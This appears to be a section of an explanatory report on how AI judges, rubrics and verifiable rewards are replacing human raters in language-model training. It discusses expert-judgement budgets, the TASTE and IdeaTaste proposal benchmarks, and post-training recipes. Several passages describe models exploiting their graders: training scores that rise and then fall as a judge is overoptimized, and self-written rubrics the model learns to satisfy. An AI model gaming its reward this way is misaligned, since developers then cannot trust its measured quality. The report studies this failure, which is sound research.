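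A rubric can be a yes-or-no checklist, which is easy to add up but coarse, or written criticism, which can express more but is harder to turn into a number. In some newer systems, models write the rubrics themselves and revise them during training. Shan and Shao warn that this can let the criteria drift, and that errors in the rubric and the model can reinforce each other. Developers would need some outside standard to tell a better rubric from one the model had merely learned to satisfy.

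### How much checking does an AI judge need?

Ye and Benton tested how few expert judgements an AI judge needs to stay useful. In separate experiments, they trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, to write 1,000-word stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan the first experiment for an alignment research project. A stronger Claude model stood in for a human expert whose time is scarce, and a model about as capable as the one in training acted as the everyday judge.

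Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans, but took around 100,000 judgements. Few developers could get that many careful judgements from real experts. When the researchers trained on the everyday judge's scores alone, the expert's scores rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred steps, the same pattern Gao and colleagues found with reward models. The table shows how much of the full improvement each method achieved.

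| Help for the everyday judge | Improvement in stories | Expert judgements needed | Improvement in plans | Expert judgements needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, stopping before scores fall | 8% | Only to decide when to stop | 39% | Only to decide when to stop |
| Rubrics based on the expert's comments | Up to 35% | About 50 times fewer | About 35% | About 30 times fewer |
| Further training on the expert's judgements | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer | 100% | 10 times fewer |

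Further training achieved the full improvement for stories too, with a third as many expert judgements. Rubrics were less successful. Almost all of their benefit for stories came from the first version, and for research plans they did no better than the judge's original instructions.

An everyday judge that learned only from the expert's numerical scores went wrong sooner than one that also learned from the expert's written explanations. In the experiments with rubrics and worked examples, most of the expert's judgements were used to choose between versions of the judge and to find out when training had gone too far. A human expert in this position would spend less time rating answers for training and more time checking the system that rates them.

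The expert in these experiments was itself a model, so the results show how easily one judge can learn to imitate another, but not whether the expert's judgements were right or whether human experts would be as easy to imitate.

### Choosing between research proposals

AI judges would not need this supervision if they were already as good as experts. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether they are, using proposals for AI safety research, where nobody can quickly check which proposal is better. For each of 92 pairs of proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, a model has to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred.

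The researchers often disagreed at first. Four of them scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread a proposal. Estimated agreement was 53% before the discussions. It rose to 68% for revised judgements made with strong confidence, and to 77% for the final set, in which the two scores also had to differ by at least two points.

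The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' preferences 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Almost all the other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, although some were among the best at other tasks. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals answer the same question, models focus too much on how well each one answers it. They think future models could close the gap with people.

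On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The score also measures agreement with experts, who could all be wrong about which research will succeed. A model that disagreed with them might occasionally be right but would still lose marks.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) uses another standard, the work researchers went on to do. AI agents read the literature up to the end of 2025 in four fields, including code generation, and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals. The proposals fell well short of matching the papers published in those fields in 2026. The agents were better at finding the directions researchers pursued than at turning them into concrete approaches.

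When experts compared AI proposals with published papers without knowing which were which, the AI's proposals did worst on expected success, and those with ideas that no human paper shared did worst of all. This is evidence that the unusual ideas were weak rather than improvements on the published work. It isn't conclusive, because the experts were predicting success, and they may undervalue an unfamiliar idea until somebody has tried it.

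### Training recipes and paid experts

Published training methods give some idea of how far these substitutes have replaced raters. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace the changes since InstructGPT, which made human comparisons central in 2022. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. In 2024, Llama 3's reward model was used only to select answers for further training. Tülu 3, also from 2024, used preferences from GPT-4o and added verifiable rewards after preference training. In January 2025, DeepSeek made verifiable rewards the main part of training for its R1 model.

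In 2026, several developers train specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and programming, then combine their abilities in one general model. The general model writes its own answers, and at each step training moves its probabilities for the next piece of text closer to the relevant specialist's. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each learned from more than ten specialists.

Lambert and Timbers' outlines of the 2026 recipes don't include a separate stage for learning from human comparisons. This is weak evidence that developers have stopped using such comparisons, since the outlines give little detail about where rewards come from, and a stage called "general" reinforcement learning could include human preferences. A general model could also learn from a specialist trained on ratings, without being trained on ratings directly.

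Developers pay people for work other than comparing answers. Mercor, for example, recruits professionals to write criteria for grading AI systems. A company that pays a lawyer for such criteria expects them to be useful, perhaps because its customers want better contracts. But the payment isn't evidence that the criteria reflect the lawyer's values or the interests of the people who will sign the contracts.

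*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that annotators label the data, but project managers or clients often choose which values have priority. A doctor might write an excellent rubric for a medical chatbot but have no influence over how much weight the company gives it.

### Which judgements still need people?

Coyne's three roles for raters help show which human feedback can be replaced. When raters only extend the designers' judgement to more cases, an AI judge with good instructions can do much of the rating, as long as people check it regularly. When raters supply evidence about a fact, it is usually better to use a test or measurement if one is available. These substitutes remove the need for many of the comparisons that developers used to buy.

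Other judgements have moved to an earlier step. Someone has to choose the tests, write the principles, set the weights in a rubric and decide whether the AI judge is good enough. A small group can do this for a whole model, so each member has more influence than a rater who compares a few hundred answers. Their mistakes can also do more harm, because one badly chosen weight can affect every answer the rubric grades.

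People's reports of their own experience are harder to replace. A headache remedy might improve every measurement on a patient's watch but still leave her in pain, and developers would need her report to find that out. If a representative panel has the right to decide how much risk a chatbot should help adults take, developers still have to ask the panel, even if an AI judge could predict its answer.
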